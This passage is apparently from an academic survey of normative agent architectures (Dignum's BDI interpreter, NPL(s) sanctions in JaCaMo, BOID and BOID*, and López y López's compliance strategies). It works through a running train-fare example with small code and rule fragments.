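Dignum and colleagues treat the way an agent fills such gaps as its personality. A "legalistic" agent ranks obligations above social norms, and a "social conformist" does the reverse. They suggest handling the agent's own goals the same way, as conditional statements that post events. A "selfish" agent would rank those goals above everything else, and an "indolent" one would have the goal of minimizing effort.

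Choosing among whole sets of plans can take a lot of computation. With ten unrelated obligations, each of which the agent can meet or ignore, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sets. An agent short of time could select fewer events in step 1, but it would then lose much of the benefit of considering them together. Dignum and colleagues worked through Al's case on paper and reported no experiments, so they left open how well the loop works with many norms.

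### Where goals come from

The 2000 interpreter deals mainly with demands from outside and covers little of how they compete with the agent's own desires. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) took up that question in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*. They argued that formal BDI models usually included either desires or goals but not both, and so couldn't explain how an agent gets from desires to goals.

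In Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg's model, an agent selects its goals from desires, obligations and social norms, which are three separate sources of motivation. Desires come from within the agent. Obligations usually result from something the agent has done, such as placing an order, while social norms come with membership of a group. A first process weighs the three sources and maintains a consistent set of goals, and a second turns goals into intentions. They call this a B-DOING agent, after its beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals.

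The separation allows an agent to have desires it never acts on and to intend actions it doesn't desire. A person can want to insult her boss without intending to. She can also intend to finish a paper at the weekend without any desire to work then. If goals came only from desires, a modeller would have to invent a desire to explain the second case.

The more strongly an agent is committed to its existing goals, the less likely a new obligation is to displace them. The trade-off between bold and cautious agents therefore applies to norms as well. A bold agent may keep pursuing its current goal despite a new obligation that it would have honoured if it had been choosing afresh.

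Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg illustrate the competition between the three sources with a software agent that has to buy a book as cheaply as possible. Through a series of accidents, it commits to buying from three sellers: Amazon for $40, eBay for $35 and a broker called El Cheapo for $28. It needs one copy and has $50 to spend. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, failing to pay on eBay damages the agent's public reputation, and backing out of the El Cheapo deal damages its reputation only with that broker.

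The agent should pay Amazon if it goes by the penalties for breaking its obligations, but eBay if it goes by the social norms, which give public commitments priority. Its desire to save money favours El Cheapo, because $28 plus the $10 cancellation fee is $38, still less than Amazon's price.

A general rule for combining the three rankings would be useful, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these are that the combined ranking should respect any preference all the sources share, and that no single source should always determine the result. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman showed in 1991 that the problem also arises when the rankings belong to one agent.

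Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg consider three ways to resolve conflicts between obligations, norms and desires. One is to always give the same source priority, which makes the agent "dutiful" if it puts obligations first, "social" if norms and "hedonistic" if desires. Another is to convert everything to a common scale, so that a very strong desire can outweigh a minor obligation. They object that the weights would then be the same in every situation, although gaining $10 should matter less to an agent as its income rises.

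For choices between two alternatives, they suggest a majority rule, where the agent picks the one that at least two of the three sources prefer. They admit that the rule is too simple, and it doesn't produce a choice in the book case, where each source prefers a different seller. They also suggest that the agent compare the overall consequences of each choice, but they do not say how it should score them. By luck, Amazon waives the fee and the eBay seller turns out to have misdescribed the goods, so the agent buys the book through El Cheapo without breaking any commitment.

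### Norms inside a JaCaMo agent

JaCaMo is a platform for programming multi-agent systems, and its agents run on Jason. JaCaMo already had a language for norms, the Normative Programming Language (NPL), which programmers used mainly to regulate organisations centrally. Yan and colleagues extended NPL to NPL(s), where the "s" stands for sanctions, and put its interpreter, the NPL(s) engine, inside individual agents.

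In NPL a sanction was an ordinary obligation, such as one requiring someone to collect a fine. NPL(s) has separate statements for sanctions, called sanction rules. A norm lists the rules that the engine evaluates when an obligation is fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, and each rule can have its own condition. Several norms can therefore share a sanction, and the same violation can lead to a penalty in one situation but not in another. A rule attached to fulfilment can provide a reward.

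The engine reads the norms and sanction rules, compares them with the agent's beliefs, and adds its conclusions to the belief base as normative facts, such as that an obligation is now active or that an agent owes a fine. Jason treats these facts like any other new beliefs, so they can trigger plans. Dignum and colleagues had to add a new kind of event to the interpreter for this purpose, whereas JaCaMo uses the ordinary event for a new belief.

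The program about alice and bob, which earlier illustrated how one penalty can depend on another, shows how the facts build on each other:

1. A fact with the value 20 appears. Norm n1 covers any value above 5, so the engine creates an obligation for alice to bring about a certain state within three seconds.
2. Alice misses the deadline. Her obligation becomes unfulfilled, and the engine evaluates sanction rule sr1 with her name and the value 20.
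3. The rule excuses anyone who has an emergency. The engine finds no fact about an emergency for alice, so it adds the fact that she owes a fine of 20.
4. Another fact gives a multiplier of 10. Together with the fine, it activates norm n2, which gives bob two seconds to charge alice 200.
5. If bob does so, the process ends there. If he doesn't, rule sr2 produces the fact that bob should be removed from the system.

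No norm obliges anyone to remove bob, so his removal depends on an environment that can read the fact and act on it. Missing information also affects the outcome. Without a recorded multiplier, n2 would never activate, and alice's fine would remain in the belief base with nobody responsible for collecting it. If alice had an emergency that the engine had no record of, she would still owe the fine.

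### Agents that sanction one another

Norm enforcement involves more than working out who owes what, and Yan and colleagues divide it into five capabilities, which they take from an earlier model of sanctioning. The capabilities draw on two stores of information. The "De Jure" store contains the norms and sanction rules, while the "De Facto" store is a record of past sanctions and how well they worked. The table shows how Yan and colleagues used the capabilities in their yoghurt-filling plant:

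| Capability | Task | Agents that have it in the yoghurt plant |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Notice behaviour that a norm regulates | Plant agent and unit agents |
| Evaluator | Judge whether it violates the norm and choose a sanction, taking past sanctions into account | Plant agent and unit agents |
| Executor | Apply the sanction | Plant agent, unit agents and valve agents |
| Controller | Check whether sanctions are working | None |
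| Legislator | Change the norms and sanction rules | None |

The engine serves as the detector. The rest are ordinary Jason plans, so a programmer can give an agent only those it needs, and two agents can handle the same violation differently.

The case builds on an earlier study by Land, Nardin and Vogel-Heuser (2023), *Increasing Robustness of Agents' Decision-Making in Production Automation using Sanctioning*, which addressed two problems with production agents. Their beliefs can diverge from the actual state of the machinery, and an agent that tries to get as many tasks as possible can make the whole plant less efficient.

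In the yoghurt plant, the plant agent assigns orders to unit agents, each of which runs a filling station. At each station, a valve agent estimates how fast the liquid flows and decides how long to keep the valve open. Its estimate can be wrong because liquids differ in viscosity or because residue has clogged the valve.

When a bottle contains too much or too little, the unit agent calculates how far the level is off and updates the valve agent's "image", Yan and colleagues' term for the unit agent's opinion of the valve agent. When the image is low enough to call for a corrected flow estimate, the engine adds a sanction fact, which triggers a plan in which the unit agent messages the valve agent.

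The plant agent supervises the unit agents in a similar way. It can lower a unit agent's image, and after five violations in a row it can stop giving that unit orders or call for someone to repair the station.

Yan and colleagues assume that the agents always carry out the chosen sanctions. A valve agent does not consider the penalties in advance, so it does not fill bottles more carefully to avoid them. Most of the sanctions are repairs, so the example shows little about whether the prospect of a penalty would change an agent's decision.

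The case study shows that the design can express and run a system of sanctions, but it does not measure performance. Yan and colleagues did not report how many more bottles the agents filled correctly or how much time the engine needed, and they left experiments in the real plant for later.

A later paper from the group, *A Regulation Adaptation Model for Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2025), fills in the legislator's role by letting agents create, modify and remove norms and sanction rules while the system runs. In its example, after agents have failed to fulfil a norm about orders at least three times, an agent named alice receives an obligation to design a new version within two minutes. Once she has done so, another step installs it. The task of changing a norm thus reaches the agent as a normative fact, like any other obligation.

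*A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a skateboard assembly line. If enforcement becomes a bottleneck when time is critical, the system can skip evaluation and go straight from detecting a violation to sanctioning it. This is faster, but no agent then considers the circumstances of the violation, and considering them was a main reason for introducing separate sanction rules.

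Both projects produced prototypes but no performance figures. Yan (2025) still listed validation in manufacturing as future work in *Self-Adaptive Regulation Mechanisms for a Trustworthy and Sustainable Industry of the Future*, a summary of her doctoral research.

### The passenger and the deontic event

In the fare example, the ticket obligation applies when the passenger is riding the train. If a programmer gave the Dignum interpreter that condition, the deontic event would occur only after she had boarded, too late to buy a ticket. The condition should be that she intends to ride. Like Al's norm about telling Bob, the obligation then depends on the agent's own intentions, and the potential deontic event occurs while she is still choosing what to do.

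On the calm day, she can buy a ticket and still catch the train, meeting the obligation and arriving on time. A legalistic passenger does so. A selfish one who cares most about keeping her money may board without a ticket to save 3.

On the rushed day, the legalistic passenger buys a ticket and arrives late, while a selfish passenger who puts punctuality first boards without one. Neither takes the 10% chance of an inspection into account, and the legalistic passenger would buy a ticket even if the fine were 6 instead of 60.

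The majority rule of 2002 also has her buy a ticket. Her desire to be punctual favours boarding, but the obligation and the social norm of meeting one's obligations both favour buying. In a city where nobody expects passengers to pay, that social norm is missing, so the vote is tied at one to one and the rule does not determine what she does.

The social norm also gives the passenger a reason, absent from the basic BDI model, to buy a ticket even after the operator has dismissed all its inspectors. She only has to accept the norm and rank it high enough.

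In NPL(s), the requirement and its enforcement could look like this:

```
norm fare: plans_to_ride(P)
   -> obligation(P, plans_to_ride(P), has_ticket(P), aboard(P))
   if unfulfilled: dodging(P) .

sanction-rule dodging(P) : not emergency(P)
   -> sanction(P, fine(60)) .

norm collect: sanction(P, fine(X)) & inspects(I, P)
   -> obligation(I, true, collected(P, X), '5 minutes') .
```

When the passenger plans to ride, the engine adds the obligation to her beliefs. If she boards without a ticket, an inspector whose own engine detects the violation must collect 60 from her within five minutes. When no inspector is on the train, nobody is obliged to collect the fine. The 10% does not appear in the program because it describes how often an inspector is on the train.

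How the passenger responds depends on her plans. A programmer might write this one:

```
+obligation(Me, _, has_ticket(Me), _) : .my_name(Me) & time_to_spare
   <- !buy_ticket.
```

On the calm day the context condition holds, and she starts buying a ticket. On the rushed day it doesn't hold, so Jason finds no applicable plan and discards the event, and she boards without one. The programmer decided this in advance by including `time_to_spare`. Without that condition, she would try to buy a ticket on both days.

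Even then, she might not have a ticket in time. The new belief starts a separate intention, which Jason runs alongside her intention to travel, taking a step of each in turn. Nothing makes the boarding step wait for the purchase, so she could board while still trying to buy the ticket. The programmer would have to coordinate the two intentions, for instance by making the travel plan check for the ticket before boarding.

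The passenger could also have a plan that compares the ticket price with the fine, but in the 2024 design the fine would not be among her beliefs in time, because the engine adds it as a fact only after she has violated the norm. Until then, the amount is only in the sanction rule. The 2025 version stores the rules themselves as beliefs, so a plan could look up the fine of 60 before she boards, although the programmer would still have to write the comparison.

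## Obligations ranked against desires: the BOID architecture

A designer can settle conflicts like the one in the book-buying case by fixing in advance which kind of motive wins. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent built on this principle and named after its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The design is meant for an agent that faces more demands than it can meet and whose main difficulty is deciding which desires and obligations to follow. Obligations have their own component because the agent may have to violate one to satisfy a stronger desire, or drop one to meet another.

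### Building a set of goals

Each of the four components consists of conditional rules. The rule `travel → ticket` means "if I travel, I ought to have a ticket" in the obligation component, and "if I travel, I want a ticket" in the desire component. The rules are defeasible, meaning the agent does not draw a conclusion that contradicts something it has already accepted.

The agent collects its conclusions in a consistent set called an extension, a term from default logic, which deals with rules that have exceptions. It builds the set and acts on it as follows:

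1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It finds the applicable rules. A rule is applicable if its condition is in the set and its conclusion is neither in the set nor contradicted by it.
3. It applies the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion, along with anything that follows logically.
4. It returns to step 2. The new conclusion may have made a belief rule applicable. If beliefs have the highest priority, the agent works out the expected effects of one motive before it considers the next.
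5. When no rule is applicable, it passes the set to a planner, which looks for actions to achieve the goals in it.
6. It acts, updates its four components and observes the world again.

Step 4 is the feedback loop. The requirement in step 2 that a conclusion be new comes from *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002). The 2001 definition lacks it, so a rule remains applicable after the agent has used it. Under a literal reading of that definition, the agent would apply its top rule forever and never reach the others.

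Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in Prolog, a logic programming language, to check that different agents behaved as expected on their examples. They did not measure its performance.

### Fifteen kinds of conflict

A conflict can involve any combination of the four components, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 kinds. Four are within a single component and eleven are between components. Broersen and colleagues give an example of each, including these:

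| Source of the conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | A father asked his daughter to turn off the porch light, but it was on when he last looked. |
| Obligations | He ought to be honest and polite, but the honest answer is rude. |
| Desires | He wants to smoke and to be healthy. |
| Belief and intention | He plans to visit his mother-in-law, but his car has broken down. |
| Obligation and intention | He ought to visit her, but has already planned to attend a conference that weekend. |
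| Obligation and desire | He wants to smoke in his office, where smoking is forbidden. |
| Obligation, intention and desire | He intends to go to the conference and wants a luxury hotel, but conference travellers must not use one. |
| All four | He intends to go and must not overspend, so he can combine a cheap flight with a good hotel or an expensive flight with a cheap one. He wants the good hotel, but knows that his secretary has booked the expensive flight. |

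The order of the components resolves conflicts between them. For conflicts within a component, the designer also has to rank that component's rules.

### The order defines the type of agent

The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six "realistic" orders, in which beliefs come first. An agent that ranked an intention above its beliefs would still set out in the broken car, and one that ranked a desire above them would be engaging in wishful thinking.

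The name of an order lists the components from highest priority to lowest. An agent is social if its obligations come before its desires, and selfish if they come after. An agent is simple-minded, or stable, if its prior intentions come before both.

| Order | Type | What happens to prior intentions |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social, simple-minded | They override obligations and desires. |
| BIDO | Selfish, simple-minded | They override obligations and desires. |
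| BOID | Social | They yield to obligations but override desires. |
| BDIO | Selfish | They yield to desires but override obligations. |
| BODI | Social, open-minded | They yield to both. |
| BDOI | Selfish, open-minded | They yield to both. |

These labels resemble Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies, which determine when an agent drops an intention. The order instead determines what takes priority in a conflict.

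Broersen and colleagues work through the four-way conference conflict with a BIOD agent and a BIDO agent. Both first add the belief that the flight is expensive and the intention to attend. The social agent, BIOD, then applies its obligation and adds the goal of not overspending. This goal goes back to the belief component. Because an expensive flight is already booked, the agent can avoid overspending only by taking a cheap hotel, so it adds the cheap hotel and its desire for a good one no longer applies. The selfish agent, BIDO, applies its desire before its obligation and ends up with the good hotel.

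The example has no rule stating that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. By the paper's own definition, the selfish agent could still apply its obligation afterwards, and would then aim to stay in the good hotel without overspending. A BOID agent detects a conflict only if its rules express it. Dastani and van der Torre avoid this problem in a similar example about a trip to Washington, in which the agent believes both that a cheap room won't be near the conference and that a room near the conference won't be cheap.

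### The passenger on the rushed day

The fare example needs the same pair of beliefs:

```
observation:  rushed
intention:    true → travel
belief:       travel & rushed & ticket   → ¬punctual
belief:       travel & rushed & punctual → ¬ticket
obligation:   travel → ticket
desire:       travel → punctual
```

The condition `true` makes the intention unconditional, and `¬` means "not". The two simple-minded passengers reason as follows:

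| Stage | Social (BIOD) | Selfish (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | `rushed` | `rushed` |
| Intention | `travel` | `travel` |
| First motive | `ticket`, from the obligation | `punctual`, from the desire |
| Feedback to beliefs | `¬punctual` | `¬ticket` |
| Remaining motive | The desire is not applicable. | The obligation is not applicable. |
| Result | She buys a ticket and arrives late. | She boards without a ticket. |

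On the calm day, `rushed` is not in the set, so neither belief rule applies and both passengers aim to have a ticket and be punctual. If the selfish passenger also wanted to keep her money, and had beliefs linking that desire to the ticket, she would board without a ticket even on the calm day.

A social passenger may violate the norm too. Suppose she already has the intention `travel → first_train` and believes that on a rushed day she can't both catch that train and buy a ticket. In the order BIOD, her intention comes before her obligation, so she boards without a ticket, whereas in the order BOID she buys one. Broersen and colleagues accept the violation as a consequence of keeping intentions stable.

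### Comparing complete outcomes

In the procedure so far, the agent sees the effects of applying one rule before it applies another, but it can't take a conclusion back, even if the effects are bad. To compare the effects of different choices, it needs more than one extension.

Broersen and colleagues therefore let rules have equal priority. When several applicable rules tie for the highest priority, the agent copies the set once for each rule and continues with every copy. Another component then selects one of the finished extensions and sends it to the planner. If the planner can't find a feasible plan, the component sends the next best extension. The selected extension supplies the agent's new intentions, which count as prior intentions in the next round.

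The difference shows in the example of Al, who is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris but can't do both, and who should tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. If the two obligations tie, there are two extensions: one contains Bob's task, and the other contains Chris's task, the failure to do Bob's, and the duty to tell Bob. Al therefore sees that duty before he decides. Dignum and colleagues introduced potential deontic events for the same purpose.

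Al still has to choose between the extensions. Broersen and colleagues list options including a random choice, the extension with the most desires, and the one that overlaps most with the others, but admit that every option has drawbacks. They also mention attaching gains and losses to the rules, which would lead to the numerical weighing that other designs use, but they leave the question open.

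### Small obligations and great needs

A passenger travelling to a dying relative has a much stronger reason to catch the train than one who wants to be at her desk by nine. If both reasons are desires, the order BIOD ranks the obligation to buy a ticket above both, so both passengers miss the train to buy a ticket costing 3. The order BIDO has the opposite fault, because any desire, even to finish a cup of coffee, overrides every obligation that conflicts with it.

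Dastani and van der Torre concede that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires but other desires above other obligations. They suggest dividing the components further. A designer could split desires into urgent and ordinary ones and rank obligations between them. The procedure already allows such mixed rankings because it can give each rule its own priority. Only the definition of an agent type requires all of a component's rules to rank together. KGP, another logic-based agent model, has an extension called N-KGP that adds obligations. According to *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), N-KGP also sets priorities among different types of goals and actions.

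Splitting the components would get the passenger to her relative, but the designer has to foresee which needs are urgent. The finer ranking also still gives only an order, so five desires that each rank just below an obligation can't together outweigh it, and a desire that ranks just above it overrides it however small the difference.

### A fine without a sanction

BOID has no explicit sanctions, but a designer can represent the fine by giving the selfish passenger the belief `travel & ¬ticket → fined` and the desire `travel → ¬fined`. If she would rather avoid the fine than be punctual, one would expect her to buy a ticket.

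She applies the stronger desire first and adds `¬fined`. No rule connects this to buying a ticket, so she next adds `punctual`, and `¬ticket` then follows from her beliefs. The belief that she will be fined is not applicable, because its conclusion contradicts `¬fined`, which is already in the set. She boards without a ticket, expecting to be on time and to pay nothing, which is wishful thinking even though her beliefs have the highest priority.

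This happens because the procedure does not apply rules in reverse. It does not infer "ticket" from "having no ticket leads to a fine" and "no fine". The designer has to add that inference as another belief, `travel & ¬fined → ticket`, and the passenger then buys a ticket and arrives late.

Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, gives an example with a worse outcome, adapted from Jörg Hansen. An agent of type BIOD intends to go to a party. If it goes, it wants to drive, and it has an obligation to drink with its friends. If it drives, it intends not to drink. When the agent has only decided to go, the intention not to drink does not yet apply, so the agent takes on the obligation to drink. It then adds the desire to drive. The intention not to drink now applies, but it contradicts the obligation the agent has already taken on, so the agent drinks and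 drives. Broersen, one of the original designers, wonders whether this is really an error, but it looks like one for an agent whose intentions are supposed to override its obligations.

Even with all the necessary rules, the amount of the fine and the 10% chance of an inspection have no effect. The passenger either believes she will be fined or doesn't, and her desire to avoid a fine has the same rank whether the fine is 6 or 60.

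### Choosing goals before planning

BOID settles conflicts before the planner looks for actions. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, defend dividing an agent in this way on engineering grounds. A designer can solve several small problems and then coordinate the parts, and can change or reuse one part as long as its inputs and outputs stay the same. For example, the designer could replace the rules for beliefs with a probabilistic method. The separation also lets the agent generate its own goals, whereas PRS, in Dastani and van der Torre's account, selects from goals it already has.

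In 2020 Broersen questioned the arrangement, asking why an agent should consider something when resolving conflicts if it has no way to make it true. Suppose the ticket machine is out of order, but the passenger has no rule that connects this to buying a ticket. The social passenger gives up being punctual in favour of the ticket, and finds out only during planning that she can't buy one. She can try the next extension if she has built several, but otherwise she has given up being punctual for nothing. Broersen suggested recording how much control the agent has over each proposition, but noted that this would require a new semantics.

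### Deriving goals from preferences

BOID starts with separate rules for desires and intentions. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) instead derives both from a single ranked list of outcomes the agent finds acceptable. It uses defeasible logic, which also allows rules to have exceptions and includes a relation that determines which rule prevails when two conflict.

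In their example, Alice has three desires for Saturday. Her first choice is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home. Visiting John is her goal. If she believes he is away, she can't intend to visit him, so she intends to visit her parents. If he is at home but under confinement, and the law forbids visits, she still intends to visit him, but her "social intention" is to visit her parents, because a social intention must not violate a norm.

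For the passenger on the rushed day, the list could be boarding at once, then taking the next train with a ticket. A norm forbids boarding without a ticket. The same list then gives four attitudes:

| Attitude | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | The outcome is acceptable. | Boarding at once and taking the next train |
| Goal | It is the most preferred. | Boarding at once |
| Intention | It is the most preferred that her beliefs don't rule out. | Boarding at once |
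| Social intention | It is the most preferred that neither her beliefs nor the norms rule out. | Taking the next train |

Governatori and colleagues let the agent or its designer decide whether to comply. A designer could have the passenger act on her social intention on most days and on her plain intention in an emergency, but the logic does not determine what counts as an emergency.

Obligations can also form ranked lists. In one rule, a driver must not cause damage. If she does, she must compensate the victim, and if she fails to do that, she faces foreclosure. Similarly, a passenger must have a ticket or else pay the fine. Such a list represents the penalty explicitly, which BOID does not, but it doesn't include the penalty's likelihood or weigh its size against the passenger's preferences.

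Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all the conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set, and they say that most comparable frameworks need exponential time. They acknowledge that the hard part is translating ordinary-language descriptions into rules.

Their logic also turns some beliefs into goals. A son who wants to be in Rome in August for his parents' anniversary acquires the goal of being in Italy, even though he would normally avoid Italy then. They accept that someone who intends to go to the dentist also intends the pain, a result that Rao and Georgeff's logic was designed to prevent.

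### Reasoning back from a purpose

A BOID extension mixes beliefs with goals. The social passenger's extension contains both `ticket` and `¬punctual`, but doesn't show that she is aiming for the first and only expects the second. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit: a belief should fit the world, while a person with a desire or an intention tries to make the world fit it. Broersen suggested in 2020 that each proposition in an extension should be labelled with its direction of fit.

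In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) keep forward rules for beliefs and intentions but write desires and obligations as backward rules, which lead from a purpose to what it requires. An example of a backward rule is "in order to save a life, you ought to help". They call this abduction, after the kind of inference that goes from a result to something that would produce it.

In an example from Richmond Thomason, an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if some is available. If the belief is a forward rule, the agent infers from its desire for decaf that decaf is available. Putting beliefs first doesn't prevent this, because the feedback loop passes the desire to the belief component. In BOID\*, availability is a requirement of the goal, so the agent intends to have decaf if it is available. If the agent believes that there is none, it intends not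 to have any.

Backward rules can also explain a priority. An agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across a drowning child. A designer could simply rank helping above keeping the appointment in the original BOID, but the program would contain no reason for the ranking. In BOID\* the agent reasons from two purposes:

1. To keep its promises, it ought to meet the friend. To save a life, it ought to help the child.
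2. The designer has ranked saving a life above keeping promises, so the second chain of reasoning prevails.
3. The agent adds the intention to help if a child is drowning.
4. Helping rules out lunch, so the priority of its earlier intention to meet the friend falls to zero.

The agent then derives its new goals by forward reasoning with the revised intentions. Obligations and desires affect these goals only through the intentions that deliberation created or changed.

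A designer could link the hospital passenger's immediate boarding to the purpose of saving a life, and buying a ticket to the purpose of paying one's share. If saving a life ranks higher, she boards without buying a ticket. But the obligation to buy a ticket always outranks an ordinary desire to be punctual, because Pandžić and colleagues assume an agent whose desires rank lowest. They planned to replace such priorities with rules about when obligations matter more than desires. They tested the design on worked examples and did not report an implementation.

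### Whether a BOID agent could be ethical

A social BOID agent puts its obligations first, but that makes it ethical only if the obligations are good. In 2020, Broersen asked where the agent's morality comes from. The immediate answer is its obligation rules, which come from the programmer. He doubted that a rule such as "you need to help your neighbour" could be a true moral source, because the programmer would have to write a separate rule for every situation of that kind.

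An agent could learn its rules from examples of human judgement, but Broersen thought this would lead to moral relativism, presumably because the agent would adopt the morality of whoever supplied the examples. He preferred a fifth component for general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance. The social passenger, who buys a ticket even though it makes her miss the train to her dying relative, lacks proportionality. Broersen did not formalise these principles, and he left open whether designers can build agents only for legal settings, where someone else has already written the rules.

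## Rewards and punishments weighed against goals: the López y López framework and NBDI

An agent that weighs sanctions compares what it would lose by complying with a norm and by violating it, whereas a BOID agent only ranks its motives. López y López (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, built a framework for such agents on the principle that a sanction influences an agent only if it affects the agent's own goals. If a mother promises her son a spinach pie for cleaning his room and he doesn't like spinach, the promise gives him no reason to clean it. Likewise, the threat of social rejection makes people follow fashion only if they care about acceptance.

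To make the comparison, the agent needs a measure of how much each goal matters. In the framework, the agent has motivations, which are preferences with a numerical intensity that can change with its beliefs. A goal is as important as the strongest motivation behind it, and a set of goals is as important as its most important member. López y López mentions that one could add up the intensities instead, but she only needed some way to compare goals. The choice affects behaviour, because an agent that considers only the most important goal will give up ten minor goals to save one that is slightly more important than any of them.

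### What a norm contains

Norms in the framework have seven parts. López y López uses a council tax as an example, and the ticket norm fits the same format:

| Part | Council tax | Train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | People over 18 | Passengers |
| Beneficiaries | City council | Train operator |
| Normative goals | Paying council tax | Having a ticket |
| Context | November each year | Planning to ride |
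| Exceptions | Full-time students | Medical emergencies |
| Rewards | None | None |
| Punishments | Fine of up to £100 | Fine of 60 |

This format adds beneficiaries, exceptions and rewards compared with the five-part ADICO format. It has no separate part for "must" or "must not", because a prohibition is a norm whose goal is to avoid something. The addressees, normative goals and context can't be empty, since a norm has to require something of somebody in some situation.

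In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno prescribe goals, where many other models prescribe actions, because an agent with a goal can choose how to reach it. The passenger can buy her ticket at a machine, order it online or borrow a colleague's season ticket.

The rewards and punishments attached to a norm determine its type. An obligation always has a punishment, and a social commitment, such as a deal between friends, always has a reward. A social code, such as giving elderly people priority for seats on a bus, has neither.

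### Secondary norms

A punishment is also a goal, but someone other than the offender has to achieve it. The framework therefore includes secondary norms, which become active when an agent fulfils or violates another norm. If a student doesn't pay her accommodation fees, an enforcement norm specifies what the hall manager must do. If factory workers produce their daily quota, a reward norm obliges their manager to pay their salaries.

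For one norm to enforce another, it has to meet two conditions:

```
enforces(n1, n2)  ⇔  violating n2 activates n1
                     and  punishments(n2) ⊆ normative goals(n1)
```

The second condition requires the enforcer's duties to include the punishment the offender faces. If the ticket norm sets a fine of 60, the inspector's norm must include collecting 60. The passenger can also read the amount in the ticket norm before she boards, which she cannot do in the 2024 version of NPL(s).

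Secondary norms also limit who may punish. Without them, several agents might punish the same offender, or an offender might refuse to accept the punishment. López y López lets whoever writes the norms decide where the chain of enforcement stops. If a norm has no enforcement norm, nobody is entitled to punish its violation.

### Joining a society and adopting its norms

An agent decides whether to join a society before it considers whether to comply with that society's norms. In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno propose a test for this decision, called the social satisfaction condition. The agent joins if the goals that membership would help are at least as important as the goals that its new responsibilities would hinder. On joining, it adopts the norms addressed to it.

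If the society later issues a new norm, the agent adopts it when four conditions hold:

1. The norm applies to the agent.
2. The agent has not already adopted it.
3. A recognised authority issued it.
4. The agent has a reason to stay in the society.

An agent may stay in a society because the social satisfaction condition still holds. It may also stay because it has not yet done something it decided to do, because it owes another member a favour, because a friend in the society needs help, or because another member could harm one of its important goals if it left. The authority's motives for issuing rules don't affect whether members adopt them. For example, a businessman may issue rules to increase his profits, and his employees will adopt them as long as they want to keep their jobs.

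Adoption gives the agent its own copy of the norm, which becomes active when the agent believes that the context holds and that no exception does. The agent then decides whether to comply and updates its goals:

```
new goals = (old goals ∪ normative goals of accepted norms)
            \ ( goals that complying hinders
              ∪ goals that the rewards take care of
              ∪ goals that the punishments for rejected norms hinder )
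```

Suppose a taxpayer wants a holiday abroad and a new roof. Paying her council tax would use up the holiday money, and the fine for not paying would use up the roof money. If she decides to pay, she adds paying the tax to her goals and drops the holiday. Otherwise, she keeps the holiday and drops the roof. She also removes from her goals anything that a reward will achieve, because she no longer has to work for it.

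She gives up on the roof as soon as she decides to violate the norm, before anyone has fined her. To keep the model simple, López y López and her co-authors assume that punishments always follow violations and rewards always follow compliance. They acknowledge that in practice the punishment or reward may not come.

### Nine compliance strategies

López y López defines nine ways for an agent to decide whether to comply:

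| Strategy | When the agent complies |
|---|---|
| Social | Always |
| Rebellious | Never |
| Fearful | The norm has a punishment of any kind. |
| Greedy | The norm has a reward of any kind. |
| Pressured | The punishment would hinder more important goals than complying would. |
| Opportunistic | The reward would help more important goals than complying would hinder. |
| Simple imitation | Another addressee has complied. |
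| Reasoned imitation | Another addressee has complied and received the reward, or has violated the norm and received the punishment. |
| Reciprocation | The beneficiaries have complied with norms that benefited the agent. |

Sanctions work through an agent's goals in the pressured and opportunistic strategies, but not in the greedy strategy. A greedy boy who hates spinach would still clean his room to get a spinach pie.

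An agent can use different strategies for norms that conflict with its goals and norms that don't. López y López calls an agent social-selfish if it complies with every norm that doesn't conflict with its goals and acts selfishly about the rest. A selfish agent combines the pressured and opportunistic strategies. In her description, a selfish agent complies if either the punishment or the reward gives it enough reason, but her formula joins the two conditions with "and". Under the formula as written, the agent neither accepts nor rejects a norm that has an effective fine and no reward, such as the ticket norm.

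Suppose the passenger in the fare example follows the pressured strategy, and keeping her money is a single goal. Buying a ticket and paying the fine both hinder that goal, so the fine never hinders anything more important than the ticket does. She therefore never buys a ticket, even on the calm day and even if the fine is 6,000.

To avoid this, the designer has to divide the goal according to what the money is for. Suppose buying a ticket means going without a coffee, which has an importance of 2, paying the fine means missing a concert, which has an importance of 4, and being punctual has an importance of 5. On the calm day, she buys a ticket because the concert matters more to her than the coffee. On the rushed day, she boards without one because being punctual matters more to her than the concert. She then gives up on the concert, although there is only a 10% chance that an inspector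 will come.

The frequency of inspections can affect her only if she uses reasoned imitation, because she then watches what happens to other passengers. She buys a ticket if she sees an inspector fine somebody, but not if she sees somebody travel without a ticket and go unpunished. At an inspection rate of 10%, she will see far more people go unpunished than fined.

### Simulated societies

López y López wrote a simulator in Java to find out how some of these strategies affect an agent and the agents around it. She tested social, rebellious, selfish and social-selfish agents in ten societies. Four societies had one type of agent, and six mixed two types in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25.

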